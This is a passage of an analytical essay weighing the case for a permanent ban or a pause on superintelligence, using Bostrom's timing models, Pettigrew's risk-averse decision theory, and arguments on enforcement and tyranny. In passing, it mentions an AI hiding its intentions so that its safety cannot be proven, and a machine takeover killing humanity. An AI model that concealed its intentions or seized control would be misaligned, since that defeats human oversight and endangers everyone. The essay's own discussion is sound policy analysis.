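Jones and Bostrom also count different people. Jones includes future births, so extinction destroys more value in his model than in Bostrom's. This difference matters especially when society can wait. Suppose we ignore individual deaths and count only how long humanity survives. Let the annual risk of extinction be 0.1 percent without superintelligence and 0.01 percent after a successful launch. If the risk of the launch starts at 50 percent and shrinks by a tenth each year, Bostrom's formula gives an optimal wait of about 39 years, when the launch risk is below 1 percent. When only present people's life-years counted, the optimal wait was 9.4 years and the acceptable launch risk was 19 percent.

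A permanent ban does badly even when we count only humanity's survival. With those annual risks, humanity would last 1,000 years on average under a ban and 10,000 years after a successful launch. If the only options are launching now and never launching, the break-even probability of catastrophe at launch is 90 percent, or about 68 percent under REU with k = 2. So concern for future generations may be a strong reason to wait but not a reason to give up the technology. The conclusion would change if people could make themselves equally safe by other means.

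### The dangers of enforcing restraint

Restraint also requires someone to enforce it. Bostrom lists many ways a pause on AI could backfire, and several apply even more strongly to a permanent ban. A country might continue the work in secret, or accuse another of doing so and start a conflict. A ban that exempted national security could move AI from companies to armed forces, with less public oversight. Tight international enforcement might avoid both problems, but the apparatus could become a worldwide totalitarian system. Even if the ban held, people would not have advanced AI to help them against other threats, such as engineered diseases.

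One critic discussing *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on the online forum LessWrong replied that many items on the list describe a failed pause. If development continues secretly, for example, society has not given up the technology. But a government can only choose to attempt a ban, so it has to consider how likely the attempt is to fail and what would happen if it did. The critic also doubted that controlling large data centers would require totalitarianism, since governments already control nuclear material and chemical weapons without it. That comparison is reassuring as long as dangerous AI needs large data centers. Bostrom worries that better chips and algorithms could eventually let people run it on ordinary computers, and a permanent ban would have to keep working after that.

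The 97 percent figure does not come from these dangers. If a ban left people with an additional 0.1 percent chance of extinction each year, their life expectancy would fall only from 40 years to 38.5. For people alive today, aging is a much larger threat than the catastrophes that superintelligence might prevent.

### The wish that humanity continue

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that Bostrom leaves out future people even though much of his earlier work was about their importance. Bostrom says that he leaves them out, but Häggström calls this a "deniability clause," because readers will take away a case for speed while Bostrom can say that he only worked out what one perspective implies. Bostrom's paper does sometimes drop the qualification. Its conclusion calls surgery the appropriate analogy, but a failed operation doesn't kill everyone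 else or prevent all later generations from existing.

Bostrom answered similar complaints on the forum. He said he doesn't think the person-affecting perspective is correct all things considered, but it may be part of a more plausible view, so its implications are worth working out. He added that governments act more as if they cared about their present citizens than as if they cared equally about everyone who might ever live. That may be true, but a government could care much less about future people than about present ones and still consider extinction far worse than the deaths of everyone alive.

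Another critic on the forum applied the argument to earlier generations. Suppose people with 40 years left had been offered a gamble with a 5 percent chance of living for 1,400 years and a 95 percent chance of extinction. Taking it would have raised their remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 70, so by Bostrom's simplest model they should have accepted. If they had, almost certainly nobody would be alive today.

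Even people who count only the living should consider what the living want, and many living people want humanity to continue. Häggström points out that the models consider people's well-being but mostly ignore their other preferences. Bostrom does discuss how old people may accept a delay for the sake of their grandchildren, while young people may want to hurry for the sake of their grandparents, and he thinks these effects roughly cancel out. But no similar opposing preference offsets the wish that there be people in 500 years.

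A modest willingness to sacrifice for future generations changes the results considerably. One commenter on the forum reran Bostrom's first timing model, assuming that people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for future generations. With a starting risk of 20 percent that shrinks by a tenth each year, the wait before launch rose from 8 months to 11 years. The risk at launch would fall from about 19 percent to 6 percent, and people would still expect to live about 1,000 years.

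The strength of the wish is uncertain. Another commenter on the forum doubted that it would outweigh people's interest in their own and their parents' lives, citing falling birth rates and a survey by Stefan Schubert and colleagues. Participants in that survey did not find extinction uniquely bad when asked in the simplest way.

Another objection starts from a footnote in which Bostrom says the probability of catastrophe could stand for the expected share of people who die. His simplest model therefore treats a 97 percent chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 97 percent of people. Jones makes the same assumption. A critic on the forum found it horrible to kill 97 percent of humanity so that the rest could live for 1,400 years, and argued that the gamble is even worse because it would probably leave no one to carry on.

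Bostrom replied that the model shows only when life expectancy rises, not which risks are acceptable. He added that deliberately killing people at random may differ morally from allowing technology to progress, and would make people's lives extremely unequal. Applying REU to humanity's total years of life does not avoid the critic's problem, because the certain killing would leave an average of 42 years per person, slightly more than the 40 years under a ban. With k = 2, a society would therefore reject the 97 percent chance of extinction but accept the certain killing.

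### Consent

Häggström also objects that Bostrom never discusses consent. He grants that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a complete ban, but he thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence. He expects most people would refuse even a 1 percent risk of extinction in exchange for living to 1,000. Overriding them on the grounds that they have misjudged their own interests would be paternalistic.

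The surgery analogy works against Bostrom here, because a surgeon needs the patient's permission however good the odds are. Bostrom said on the forum that one can analyze the tradeoffs to inform a decision without settling who should make it. That is a fair defense of the calculations, but it means they can't justify launching without consent. A vote wouldn't fully solve the problem of consent, since a majority that rejected the technology would be denying treatment to dying people who wanted to take the risk.

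People would have good reason to vote differently. If success added 20 years to everyone's life, someone with 5 years left would increase their life expectancy by accepting any risk below 80 percent, while for someone with 60 years left the limit would be 25 percent. Bostrom points out that prioritarianism, which gives extra weight to the interests of the worst off, therefore favors an earlier launch, because people who are old, sick or poor generally have less to lose. A society could accept both prioritarianism and Buchak's extra weight for the worst outcomes, in which case the first would favor launching earlier and the second would favor waiting.

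### Other routes to longer lives

Several critics on the forum argued that people don't have to choose between superintelligence and ordinary death. More limited AI might speed up medical research without being able to take over. Researchers might slow aging without advanced AI, or people might turn to cryonics, preserving their bodies at very low temperatures in the hope that later doctors could revive them.

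Even a modest chance of success by another route greatly strengthens the case for relinquishing the technology. Suppose people have a one-in-four chance of reaching the same 1,400-year life expectancy under a ban. Life expectancy under the ban then averages 380 years, and the break-even probability falls from 97 to 73 percent. Under REU with k = 2, it falls from 83 to 70 percent. The drop is smaller because a risk-averse society also discounts the chance that the other route will work.

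Bostrom considers what would happen if death rates fell to the same low level before the launch. If the technology is already available and has a 50 percent chance of causing extinction, the best pause rises from 1.3 years to 6.3 years at a 3 percent discount rate, and is 14.9 years at 1.5 percent. One critic complained that he never estimates how likely such a medical breakthrough is, although it could change his conclusions more than many of the factors he models in detail.

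On the forum, Bostrom agreed that progress in cryonics or in slowing aging would be a good reason to wait longer. But he noted that research on aging has been slow and that hardly anyone has signed up for cryonics, even though he thinks there is a decent chance it already works. He also said that if people could become safe both individually and collectively, the person-affecting perspective would favor developing AI much more slowly.

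## The case that risk aversion lowers the value of preventing extinction

Bostrom's calculations leave out futures worse than death. If we include them, preventing extinction is a gamble too, because it could lead to either a long, happy future or a long, miserable one. Pettigrew argues that a moderately risk-averse person who cares about humanity's total happiness should therefore want extinction to become more likely. He presents this "not as an argument for hastening extinction, but as a challenge to longtermism," the view that the most urgent priorities are securing a long future for humanity and making that future good. He thinks the conclusion must be wrong but can't say which step of the argument fails.

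When people want to give up a dangerous technology, it is usually to prevent extinction. If risk aversion makes preventing extinction less valuable, it could weaken the case for a ban.

### Four futures and two charities

In Pettigrew's model, someone with a lot of money to give away can donate it to the Happy Future Fund, an imaginary charity that works to reduce the risk of extinction. They can instead donate it to the Quiet End Foundation, another imaginary charity, which works toward a painless end to humanity, or they can do nothing. The unit of value is one year of human life at an extraordinary level of happiness, here called an excellent life-year.

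| Future | What happens | Value in excellent life-years | Probability if the donor does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10 billion people at any time for a billion years, nearly all of them extremely happy | 10¹⁹ | 1 in 100,000 |
| Middling | A long but mediocre future, or a shorter and happier one | 10¹¹ | About 99% |
| Extinction | Humanity dies out within a century, after mediocre lives | 10⁴ | 1 in 100 |
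| Long and miserable | As many people for as long, nearly all of them in unremitting pain | −10¹⁹ | 1 in 10 million |

The best and worst futures have equal and opposite values, but Pettigrew makes the best one 100 times as likely as the worst because longtermists often expect well-being to keep rising as it has over the past thousand years.

A donation to either charity changes the chance of extinction by 1 in 100,000. (The paper's wording is "one in ten thousand," but its formulas use 1 in 100,000.) The probabilities of the other three futures change in proportion, so a gift to the Happy Future Fund raises each of them, including the probability of the miserable future, by about a thousandth of a percent of its current level.

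### Why the ranking reverses

Under expected utility, the gift to the Happy Future Fund is worth about a billion excellent life-years. Nearly all of that comes from the slightly higher chance of the best future. The higher chance of misery takes away only about 1 percent of the gain, because misery is a hundred times less likely to begin with. Pettigrew compares this with spending the same money to save a hundred young children, which would add about 7,000 ordinary years of life.

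Under REU with k = 1.5, the best future gets a weight of (1/100,000)^1.5, or about 3 in 100 million. The miserable future has a probability of 1 in 10 million, which REU raises to a weight of about 1.5 in 10 million. The best future therefore gets only about a fifth as much weight as the miserable one, even though it is a hundred times as likely.

The next table shows what a gift to the Happy Future Fund changes, in millions of excellent life-years.

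| Source of the change | Expected utility | REU with k = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Long, happy future more likely | +1,010.1 | +4.8 |
| Middling future more likely | +1.0 | +1.5 |
| Long, miserable future more likely | −10.1 | −15.2 |
| Total | +1,001.0 | −8.9 |

A gift to the Quiet End Foundation has almost exactly the opposite effects, so at k = 1.5 it is the best option, doing nothing is second, and a gift to the Happy Future Fund is the worst. This ranking does not depend on diminishing returns, since every excellent life-year counts the same however many there are.

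The reversal also applies to larger changes. If the donor does nothing, the REU of humanity's future is about −1.1 trillion excellent life-years, so certain extinction within a century would be better. As Mogensen describes it, the underlying idea is that humanity's survival is a kind of gamble. In a stronger version of the argument, even a risk-neutral donor should choose this way, because the choice should reflect the risk attitudes of the people it affects, with extra weight for the more cautious ones.

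The reversal occurs only if the future might be miserable. The Rethink Priorities model included no such possibility, and its long-term projects to reduce existential risk stayed ahead under risk-weighted expected utility (REU) alone.

### When preventing extinction becomes a loss

Let p be the probability of the best future and q the probability of the worst. Suppose that a donation raises both by a tiny fraction d of their current levels. The weight on the best future is p^k, which rises by about k × d × p^k. The weight on the worst future is 1 − (1 − q)^k. When q is small, this is close to k × q, so it rises by about k × d × q. The two futures are equally good and bad, and k × d appears in both changes, so it cancels out. Leaving the middling future aside, preventing extinction is a loss when

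p^k < q.

With Pettigrew's probabilities, preventing extinction is not worthwhile when k is above about 1.4. At k = 1.5, this result holds only if the chance of the best future is below about 2 in 100,000. Pettigrew puts that chance at 1 in 100,000, so a little more than doubling it would make preventing extinction worthwhile again.

The next table gives the chance of misery above which preventing extinction has negative value. The figures include the small effect of the middling future. The last column is for roughly the most risk-averse attitude Buchak considers reasonable.

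| Chance of the best future | Expected utility | k = 1.5 | k = 2 | k = 2.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 24 million | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 100 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 32,000 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 39 million |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 160,000 |
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 31 | 1 in 99 | 1 in 400 |

Someone whose k is 1.5 and who thinks humanity has a 1 in 10 chance of the best future should want to prevent extinction unless misery is at least about a third as likely as the best future. If they put the chance of the best future at 1 in 100,000, misery could be hundreds of times less likely than that future and still be reason enough not to prevent extinction. So the argument is strongest for people who think a wonderful future is very unlikely.

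Nobody has good estimates of either probability. People often go on living through terrible suffering, and many rulers have not cared whether their subjects were content. Both facts weaken the argument that even 1 in 10 million is too high a probability for a billion years of misery because people in constant agony could kill themselves, and rulers powerful enough to stop them could presumably make them content instead.

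Pettigrew allows for this uncertainty by considering a range of probabilities instead of a single estimate. If one option is better on every estimate in the range, the rule favors that option. This is reasonable, but at k = 1.5 the rule supports the Quiet End Foundation only if the range excludes chances of the best future above about 2 in 100,000, and few people could be confident enough to exclude them.

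Pettigrew's earlier blog post for Cardiff University has a simpler example with only three outcomes: a trillion happy lives, a trillion miserable lives, or painless extinction. Giving £100 to the Happy Future Fund raises the chance of the happy lives by 0.0002 percentage points and the chance of the miserable ones by 0.0001. Giving it to the Quiet End Foundation lowers each by 0.0001. Pettigrew says that even a slightly risk-averse donor will choose the Quiet End Foundation, but the result depends heavily on the starting probabilities, which he doesn't give. If the happy future starts at 10 percent and the miserable one at 1 percent, a donor with a k above 1.18 will choose the Quiet End Foundation. If they start at 50 and 10 percent, k must be above 1.69.

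### How moderate is k = 1.5?

This level of risk aversion seems moderate in Sheila's choices between birdwatching trips. But someone with a k of 1.5 would also rather save 32 lives for certain than take a 1 in 100,000 chance of saving a billion. On average, that gamble would save 10,000 lives, so the same risk aversion looks extreme here.

The formula r(x) = x^k links the two kinds of choice. At k = 1.5, it cuts the weight of a 50 percent chance by less than a third, but it divides the weight of a 1 in 100,000 chance by 316. Buchak's theory doesn't require that formula. Another risk function that it allows is

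r(x) = 0.4x + 0.6x².

With this function, an even chance of 100 birds is worth 35 birds for certain, compared with 35.4 under x^1.5. An 80 percent chance is worth 70.4 instead of 71.6, and a 10 percent chance is worth 4.6 instead of 3.2. The two attitudes would be hard to tell apart in a birdwatching test.

Yet they give opposite results for extinction. The new function never cuts the weight of a small chance by more than 60 percent, so the best future keeps most of its advantage over the worst. Under it, a gift to the Happy Future Fund is worth about 390 million excellent life-years, instead of a loss of 8.9 million. The ranking would reverse only if misery were at least about a quarter as likely as the best future.

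Pettigrew's plots all use functions of the form x^k, so they don't test this. His result depends on how people should treat chances thousands of times smaller than those in the examples that make risk aversion seem reasonable. A defender could reply that many people want a theory of risk to ignore a tiny chance of an enormous benefit. But REU doesn't ignore tiny chances of enormous harm, and both attitudes are needed to reverse the ranking in this model.

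### Testing the values and probabilities

The conclusion holds under several changes to the model. Pettigrew considers higher chances of extinction, including 1 in 50, a forecast from users of the website Metaculus, and 1 in 6, an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord. At k = 1.5 or above, the Quiet End Foundation still comes out ahead, whatever the starting chance of extinction. Varying the size of the donation's effect from 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100 also leaves the ranking unchanged, because neither quantity appears in the condition p^k < q.

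Pettigrew next considers what makes a future valuable. Counting animals or conscious machines would add happy beings to the best future and suffering ones to the worst. If counting them multiplied the value of every future by the same factor, the ranking would stay the same. He notes that while people have become better off over the past few centuries, the lives of livestock have become much worse and their numbers have grown enormously.

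Art, science and philosophy offer a more promising way to resist the argument. If they have value beyond the happiness they bring, they improve the best future, and the miserable future need not contain anything correspondingly bad. According to Pettigrew, the Happy Future Fund is the better choice at k = 1.5 if such goods make the best future more than about 2.5 times as valuable. At k = 1.6, they would have to make it about 8.5 times as valuable. A direct calculation from his figures gives slightly higher thresholds, about 2.9 and 9. Someone who thinks that happiness is only a small part of what matters would not find these multiples large.

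Another response is that humanity's existence is valuable in itself, even in a miserable future. Pettigrew replies that we value human beings for what they can do, such as loving one another and making discoveries, and that in the miserable future they never do these things. He gives a similar answer to people who appeal to the widespread wish that humanity continue, or to the sacrifices that past generations made for their descendants. He says people want humanity to continue in a way that is good on balance, and the miserable future would frustrate that wish too.

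Finally, Pettigrew supposes that both charities also try to improve the future people will have if they survive. They make the middling future n times as likely compared with the miserable one, and the best future 2n times as likely. At k = 1.5, the Happy Future Fund comes out ahead almost immediately as n rises. At k = 1.7, n must be nearly 5 for it to do so, and at k = 2 the Quiet End Foundation still wins at n = 9. He concludes that the future would have to improve dramatically for such a risk-averse donor to find preventing extinction worthwhile.

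But the improvement needed doesn't keep growing with k. Once n reaches 11, the Happy Future Fund wins at every k up to Buchak's limit. This is because the middling future matters more than you would expect from its small value.

### The value of a middling future

A very risk-averse donor gives the best future almost no weight, which leaves the middling and miserable futures to decide the matter. The middling future is worth only a hundred-millionth as much as the best one, but it is almost certain if humanity survives, so REU hardly discounts it. Including it changes the condition for a loss to

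p^k + 0.99^k × m < q,

where m is the value of the middling future as a share of the best one, and 0.99 is the chance of avoiding extinction. Pettigrew's m is 1 in 100 million. If the chance of misery is much below that, preventing extinction is worthwhile at any reasonable level of risk aversion.

The reversal therefore depends heavily on the assumed value of the middling future, which Pettigrew doesn't vary in any of his plots. At k = 1.5, the reversal disappears if the middling future is worth 7 times as much as he assumes. Even at Buchak's limit, it disappears if that future is worth just over 10 times as much, equivalent to a little more than a century of excellent life for 10 billion people.

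His figure is very low for a future that might last a billion years. If 10 billion people are alive throughout, it means that an average year of life is worth one hundred-millionth of an excellent year. He uses the same average for the century before extinction, so 10 billion people's lives over those hundred years are worth 10,000 excellent life-years in total, the same as 125 people living 80 excellent years each. An average that low makes sense only if the good and bad in a mediocre future almost exactly cancel out.

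Suppose instead that an average year in a long mediocre future is worth a thousandth of an excellent year. That future is then worth 10¹⁶, and preventing extinction is worthwhile unless the chance of misery is at least about 1 in 1,000, which is ten thousand times Pettigrew's figure.

A pessimist could instead assume that the suffering of farmed animals makes the middling future bad on balance, which would make preventing extinction look worse. If that future's value were below about −10¹⁴, a hundred-thousandth as bad as the worst future, preventing extinction would be a loss even in expected utility. The disagreement would then be about how good life is likely to be and would have little to do with risk aversion.

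### A ban that only lowers the risk of extinction

Imagine a technology that has no benefits and a 10 percent chance of causing extinction. If it doesn't cause extinction, humanity has the same prospects as in Pettigrew's model. Giving it up should be an easy choice. Under expected utility, a ban is worth about 9.9 trillion excellent life-years, but under the risk-averse rule with k = 1.5, a ban is a loss of about 89 billion. Someone who followed the risk-averse rule would therefore keep the technology, because extinction would also rule out the miserable future.

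A real technology would have benefits, and losing them would usually be another reason against the ban. So for a person who accepts all of Pettigrew's assumptions, risk aversion counts against banning a technology that threatens only extinction.

The results vary more when the probabilities are less extreme. The next table is again for a ban whose only effect is to remove a 10 percent chance of extinction. The first two columns give the chances of the best and worst futures under the ban, and every other outcome is worth about 0. The last two columns give the value of the ban as a percentage of the value of the best future.

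| Chance of the best future | Chance of the miserable future | Value of the ban under expected utility | Value of the ban at k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5% | +8.5% | +14.4% |
| 60% | 20% | +4.0% | +3.6% |
| 30% | 5% | +2.5% | +0.8% |
| 30% | 10% | +2.0% | −0.1% |
| 20% | 10% | +1.0% | −1.1% |

In the top row, risk aversion makes the ban more valuable, even though there is a 5 percent chance of misery. A very good future is so likely that extinction is one of the main things that could prevent it, and a cautious person will give up a lot to protect something nearly certain. In the lower rows, a very good future is unlikely, so REU discounts it heavily and the ban loses most or all of its value. Risk aversion therefore lowers the value of preventing extinction when survival would probably not lead to a very good future and might lead to a terrible one, but it can raise that value when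 a very good future is nearly certain.

These examples also assume that the ban doesn't change the relative chances of the futures without extinction. The loss would be greater if enforcing the ban made lasting tyranny more likely, but it could become a gain if the ban gave people time to build better institutions.

The assumption that the technology threatens only extinction is even more important. If the technology in the first example also added a 6 in a billion chance of the long, miserable future, that alone would make the ban the better choice at k = 1.5. So the sensitivity to misery that counts against a ban in Pettigrew's model can support one if the technology could also cause misery.

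Few dangerous technologies clearly threaten extinction and nothing else. In the Cardiff University post, Pettigrew discusses research that makes viruses more dangerous to prepare defenses against them. An engineered virus might escape and kill everyone, but someone could also hold whole societies to ransom by threatening to release it. If that led to a regime that lasted for millions of years, the technology would have caused misery without causing extinction. A machine takeover could kill every human and leave behind conscious machines that suffered, in which case human extinction wouldn't end suffering.

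How extinction happens, by contrast, makes little difference on this scale. Pettigrew's imaginary charity works toward a painless extinction, and a technological disaster is unlikely to be painless. But even if extinction meant a year of the worst possible suffering for 10 billion people, the ban's loss in the first example would shrink only from 89 billion excellent life-years to 88 billion. The possible future is so large that the suffering and death of everyone alive hardly affect the result. Many people would see this as a reason to reject the way the model adds up value, whatever they think about risk.

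Someone who fears a miserable future could work to prevent the misery directly, as Kowalczyk and Venkatesh reply, so the argument also does not show that this person should welcome extinction.

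## Which choice best avoids a miserable future, and whether it should be permanent

Even someone who cares above all about avoiding a miserable future has better options than extinction. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh suggest working against the things that could make a long future miserable, such as permanent totalitarianism, war and factory farming. Lowering the chance of misery by a given amount makes some other outcome more likely. People can agree, whatever their attitude to risk, that it is better for that outcome to be a happy or middling future than extinction.

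Pettigrew's donor has no such option, because both of his imaginary charities change the chance of extinction. A gift to the Quiet End Foundation lowers the chance of misery by only about one in a trillion and also makes the best future less likely. At k = 1.5, a gift that replaced misery with a middling future would be better than a gift to the Quiet End Foundation, even if it lowered the chance of misery by only 60 percent as much.

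One might reply that extinction is final, whereas threats such as totalitarianism can return at any time in a billion years. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh accept that these threats are hard to eliminate, but doubt that anyone could bring about extinction without making misery more likely. Too many people want children for humanity to end voluntarily. A violent attempt could fail and leave the survivors in a poorer world where countries trust each other less.

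Technologies that could cause extinction usually carry other risks too. With Pettigrew's numbers, even a tiny added chance of lasting misery made a ban the better choice.

### A ban that keeps the future small

A ban might also limit how much misery is possible. If people need a technology to settle other galaxies, giving it up rules out both a vast happy civilization and a vast miserable one. Pettigrew points out that settling space would make the best future better and the worst one worse without changing the value of extinction, which strengthens the risk-averse case for the Quiet End Foundation. A ban could avoid both of these extremes without ending humanity.

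Suppose developing a technology has a 70 percent chance of producing a utopia worth 100 and a 30 percent chance of producing misery worth −100. Its expected utility is 40, but at k = 2 its REU is −2. A ban would keep the future to a hundredth of that size, making a good outcome worth 1 and a miserable one −1. If the odds stay the same, the ban's REU is −0.02. A person with k = 2 would therefore prefer the ban to development, but would slightly prefer extinction, worth 0, to the ban.

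Making the future smaller can't by itself make a ban the best of the three choices, because shrinking a future worth having loses value, and a future not worth having is still not worth having when it is smaller but has the same odds. For the ban to beat both extinction and development, the smaller future must also have a better chance of turning out well. At k = 2, that chance must be above 71 percent. At 80 percent, the ban is worth 0.28, more than either alternative.

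It isn't obvious that a smaller future would have better odds. People on one planet might cooperate more easily, but a single regime might also control them more easily than it could control thousands of distant settlements. However, if Kowalczyk and Venkatesh are right that a quick, painless extinction is not a real option, the ban only has to be better than development. When development has a negative REU, a smaller future with the same odds meets that standard.

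Limiting the size of the future also does less to prevent a miserable one in Pettigrew's own model. His miserable future has 10 billion people suffering for a billion years, which could happen without anyone leaving Earth. A ban on leaving Earth would rule out only the much larger futures that space settlement might make possible, so his best and worst futures could both still happen.

### Tyranny from enforcing the ban

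A permanent ban needs permanent enforcement. Matthew Barnett (2023) argues in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* that maintaining a ban on AI for more than a few decades would plausibly require a global police state. Any country that broke the ban could become enormously rich, and Barnett notes that governments can't even eliminate tax havens, though countries gain much less from becoming one.

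Enforcement would also get harder over time. The price of computation has halved roughly every two to three years since 1945, so if a hardware ban made computation ten times as expensive, about a decade of further progress could cancel the increase. Better algorithms also reduce the computation needed, and they often come from small experiments or published ideas. Barnett thinks enforcers could stop that progress only by restricting what people ordinarily regard as free speech.

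Some bans have lasted without a police state. Barnett's examples include bans on above-ground nuclear tests, human cloning and editing the genes of human embryos. But breaking those bans would not make a country many times richer, whereas Barnett expects that advanced AI would. A permanent ban is therefore more dangerous to enforce when the technology is both cheap and very profitable.

Nora Belrose argues in *AI pause will likely backfire* that even a successful global pause would do more harm than good, because enforcing it would make permanent global tyranny too likely. Some supporters of a ban on frontier AI development share part of this worry. In *Can a monitoring regime last forever?*, they guess that keeping humanity at its present level of technology forever would require "draconian control of people's thoughts and activities." They want the monitoring to end eventually, even if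 it could continue without such control.

In the example above, the ban would still be better than development even if it were certain to end in misery under a tyranny that stayed small, because the ban would be worth −1 and development −2. But a regime able to stop everyone else from using a technology might keep it for itself and then spread misery on the largest scale.

Suppose the ban might lead to such a regime, worth −100, and otherwise leads to a modest future worth about 0. The next table shows how likely that regime can be before the ban becomes worse than development.

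| Chance of utopia if society develops the technology | Acceptable chance of tyranny under expected utility | Acceptable chance of tyranny at k = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | None | None |
| 70% | None | 1.0% |
| 60% | None | 15.1% |
| 50% | None | 29.3% |
| 40% | 20% | 43.4% |

In the second row, a risk-averse society gives up the ban if the ban carries a 1 percent chance of tyranny, even though development carries a 30 percent chance of misery just as bad. This is because development also has a 70 percent chance of utopia, which makes it almost as good as a safe ban at k = 2.

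Forethought's essay *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) describes a similar tradeoff, in which small terrorist groups can kill everyone on Earth. A strong world government would lower the risk of extinction this century from 1 percent to zero, but its authoritarian control would permanently make the future 5 percent less valuable. Under expected utility, the world government is the worse option, at 0.95V compared with 0.99V. Moderate risk aversion does not change this, since the government is worth creating only if k is above 5.1.

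The case against the government is stronger if it brings a small chance of extreme tyranny instead of a certain loss of freedom. Suppose it has a 2.5 percent chance of leading to misery worth −V, and otherwise the future is worth V. Its expected utility is still 0.95V, but at k = 2 its REU falls to about 0.90V, compared with 0.98V without the government.

### Is misery more likely with the technology or without it?

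These writers don't estimate the chance of lasting misery under a ban or under development, so it's hard to say which rows of the table are realistic. Pettigrew assumes a chance of 1 in 10 million for humanity's future in general and doesn't give separate figures for a ban and for development.

*Beyond Existential Risk* gives reasons to worry about both developing artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can) and permanently banning it. Developing it might permanently settle who holds power and what values they have. A dictator who gained lasting control that way could produce anything from a very good society to a maximally bad one. But a permanent ban might need a permanent world government, which the essay also lists among the events that could settle humanity's future.

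Barnett is more optimistic about development. In 2023, he noted that GPT-4, then a leading AI model, seemed to understand most of the nuances of human morality. He expected governments to regulate AI systems and companies to have good commercial reasons to make them kind. But a well-behaved AI could still do what a cruel government asked, so his argument doesn't rule out the danger of dictatorship.

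AI could also help governments enforce tyranny. Barnett quotes a future imagined by Bostrom in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, and machines interpret the recordings in real time. Banning more advanced AI might prevent the most effective versions of such a system, but governments could already build simpler ones. If they built one to enforce the ban, the ban might lead to the tyranny it was meant to prevent.

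### A pause instead of a permanent ban

A temporary ban could avoid some of these dangers. Suppose enforcement has a 1 percent chance each century of becoming a lasting tyranny. The total risk is 1 percent for a ban of 100 years, about 10 percent for 1,000 years, and 63 percent for 10,000 years. In the table's 60 percent row, the ban would become worse than development after about 1,600 years.

A pause also preserves the chance of a very good future. Barnett cites Bostrom's old calculation that a utilitarian should accept a delay of more than 10 million years to reduce existential risk by one percentage point. This supports delaying a technology, but not giving it up forever if its benefits are vast and the risk could eventually become acceptable.

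A pause may turn into a permanent ban. Germany's three-month moratorium on nuclear power in 2011 became part of a complete phase-out, although scientists soon lifted a voluntary 1974 moratorium on combining DNA from different organisms. Barnett thinks a pause on AI would probably continue by default if companies had to prove their systems safe, because an AI might hide its intentions, making its safety hard to prove. Governments might also become less willing to end the pause the longer it lasted, because more computing power could suddenly be put to use afterward.

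One remedy is to write an expiration date into the ban. *Beyond Existential Risk* suggests that major international agreements should include clauses requiring governments to reauthorize them. Governments would then have to keep deciding whether the ban was still worthwhile, using what they had learned since the last decision.

I. J. Good proved in 1967 that, under expected utility, learning more before making a decision never makes a person worse off on average, as long as the information is free and the person responds to it rationally. This isn't always true under REU.

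### Why REU can favor refusing free information

In the Allais choices, someone with a k of 2 prefers gamble B, a certain $1 million, to gamble A, which pays $5 million on tickets 90 to 99 but nothing on ticket 100.

Now suppose the person can find out, before choosing, whether the ticket is above 89. If it isn't, both gambles pay $1 million. If it is, A has a 10 in 11 chance of paying $5 million. A is then worth about 1.65 and B is worth 1, so the person will switch to A. Finding out therefore gives them A's payoffs whatever the ticket is. Since they currently prefer B, they should refuse to find out.

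Campbell-Moore and Salow describe this problem in *Avoiding Risk and Avoiding Evidence* (2019) and explain that it affects any theory that permits the usual Allais preferences, as long as people expect their later choices to follow their later preferences. Buchak's earlier explanation, in *Instrumental rationality, epistemic rationality, and evidence-gathering* (2010), is that true information can still mislead people into a choice that turns out worse than the one they would have made without it. Under expected utility, the chance of a better choice always makes up for this danger, but under REU it may not.

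The same thing can happen with a ban. Take the technology with a 70 percent chance of utopia, worth 100, and a 30 percent chance of misery, worth −100. For simplicity, let the ban be worth 0. At k = 2, development is worth −2, so an immediate permanent ban is better.

Suppose society instead pauses and does research, which is equally likely to bring good or bad news. Good news raises the chance of utopia to 90 percent, and bad news lowers it to 50 percent. After good news, development is worth 62, so society develops the technology. After bad news it is worth −50, so society makes the ban permanent. As seen before the research, this plan has a 45 percent chance of utopia, a 50 percent chance of a ban and a 5 percent chance of misery. Its REU is

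−100 + 0.95² × 100 + 0.45² × 100 = 10.5,

so pausing is better than an immediate permanent ban.

If the research can only move the chance of utopia to 75 or 65 percent, society will still develop the technology after good news, because doing so is then worth 12.5. But the plan to pause for research has a 37.5 percent chance of utopia and a 12.5 percent chance of misery, which gives it an REU of about −9.4. Banning the technology immediately would be better, and so would developing it at once.

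| Chance of utopia after good or bad news | Value of pausing under expected utility | Value of pausing at k = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 75% or 65% | 40 | −9.4 |
| 80% or 60% | 40 | −3.0 |
| 90% or 50% | 40 | 10.5 |
| 100% or 40% | 50 | 25 |

Under expected utility, developing at once is worth 40, so pausing is never worse. In the first three rows, the research makes no difference, because society would develop the technology after either result. At k = 2, pausing beats a permanent ban only if the research result could move the chance of utopia by at least about 12 percentage points in either direction. This calculation leaves out the deaths and other losses from delay, and the danger of enforcing either ban.

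### Binding later governments

It seems that a society that refuses to do research because of what it might do afterward could instead do the research and keep the ban. The philosopher Rachael Briggs made a similar point against REU, adding a small reward for accepting the information. Suppose the research also produced a medical discovery worth 1, whatever else happened. Doing the research and keeping the ban would be worth 1 for certain, but a society that expected its successors to develop the technology after weak good news would give up the discovery and choose the permanent ban, worth 0.

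In *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, Buchak replies that it depends on which choices are available. On one view, a person's future self is like another person, whom they can influence but not control. They then cannot choose now to keep the ban after good news, and it is not irrational for them to plan around what their future self will do. On another view, a person can adopt a plan and stick to it, so they can accept the information, collect the reward and ignore the news if that was the plan.

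Buchak doesn't decide between these views. She says the second may be better if the stages of one person's life have a unity that separate people lack. But a permanent ban has to bind future governments and generations, who are separate people, so the solution that works best for an individual may be the hardest for a society to use.

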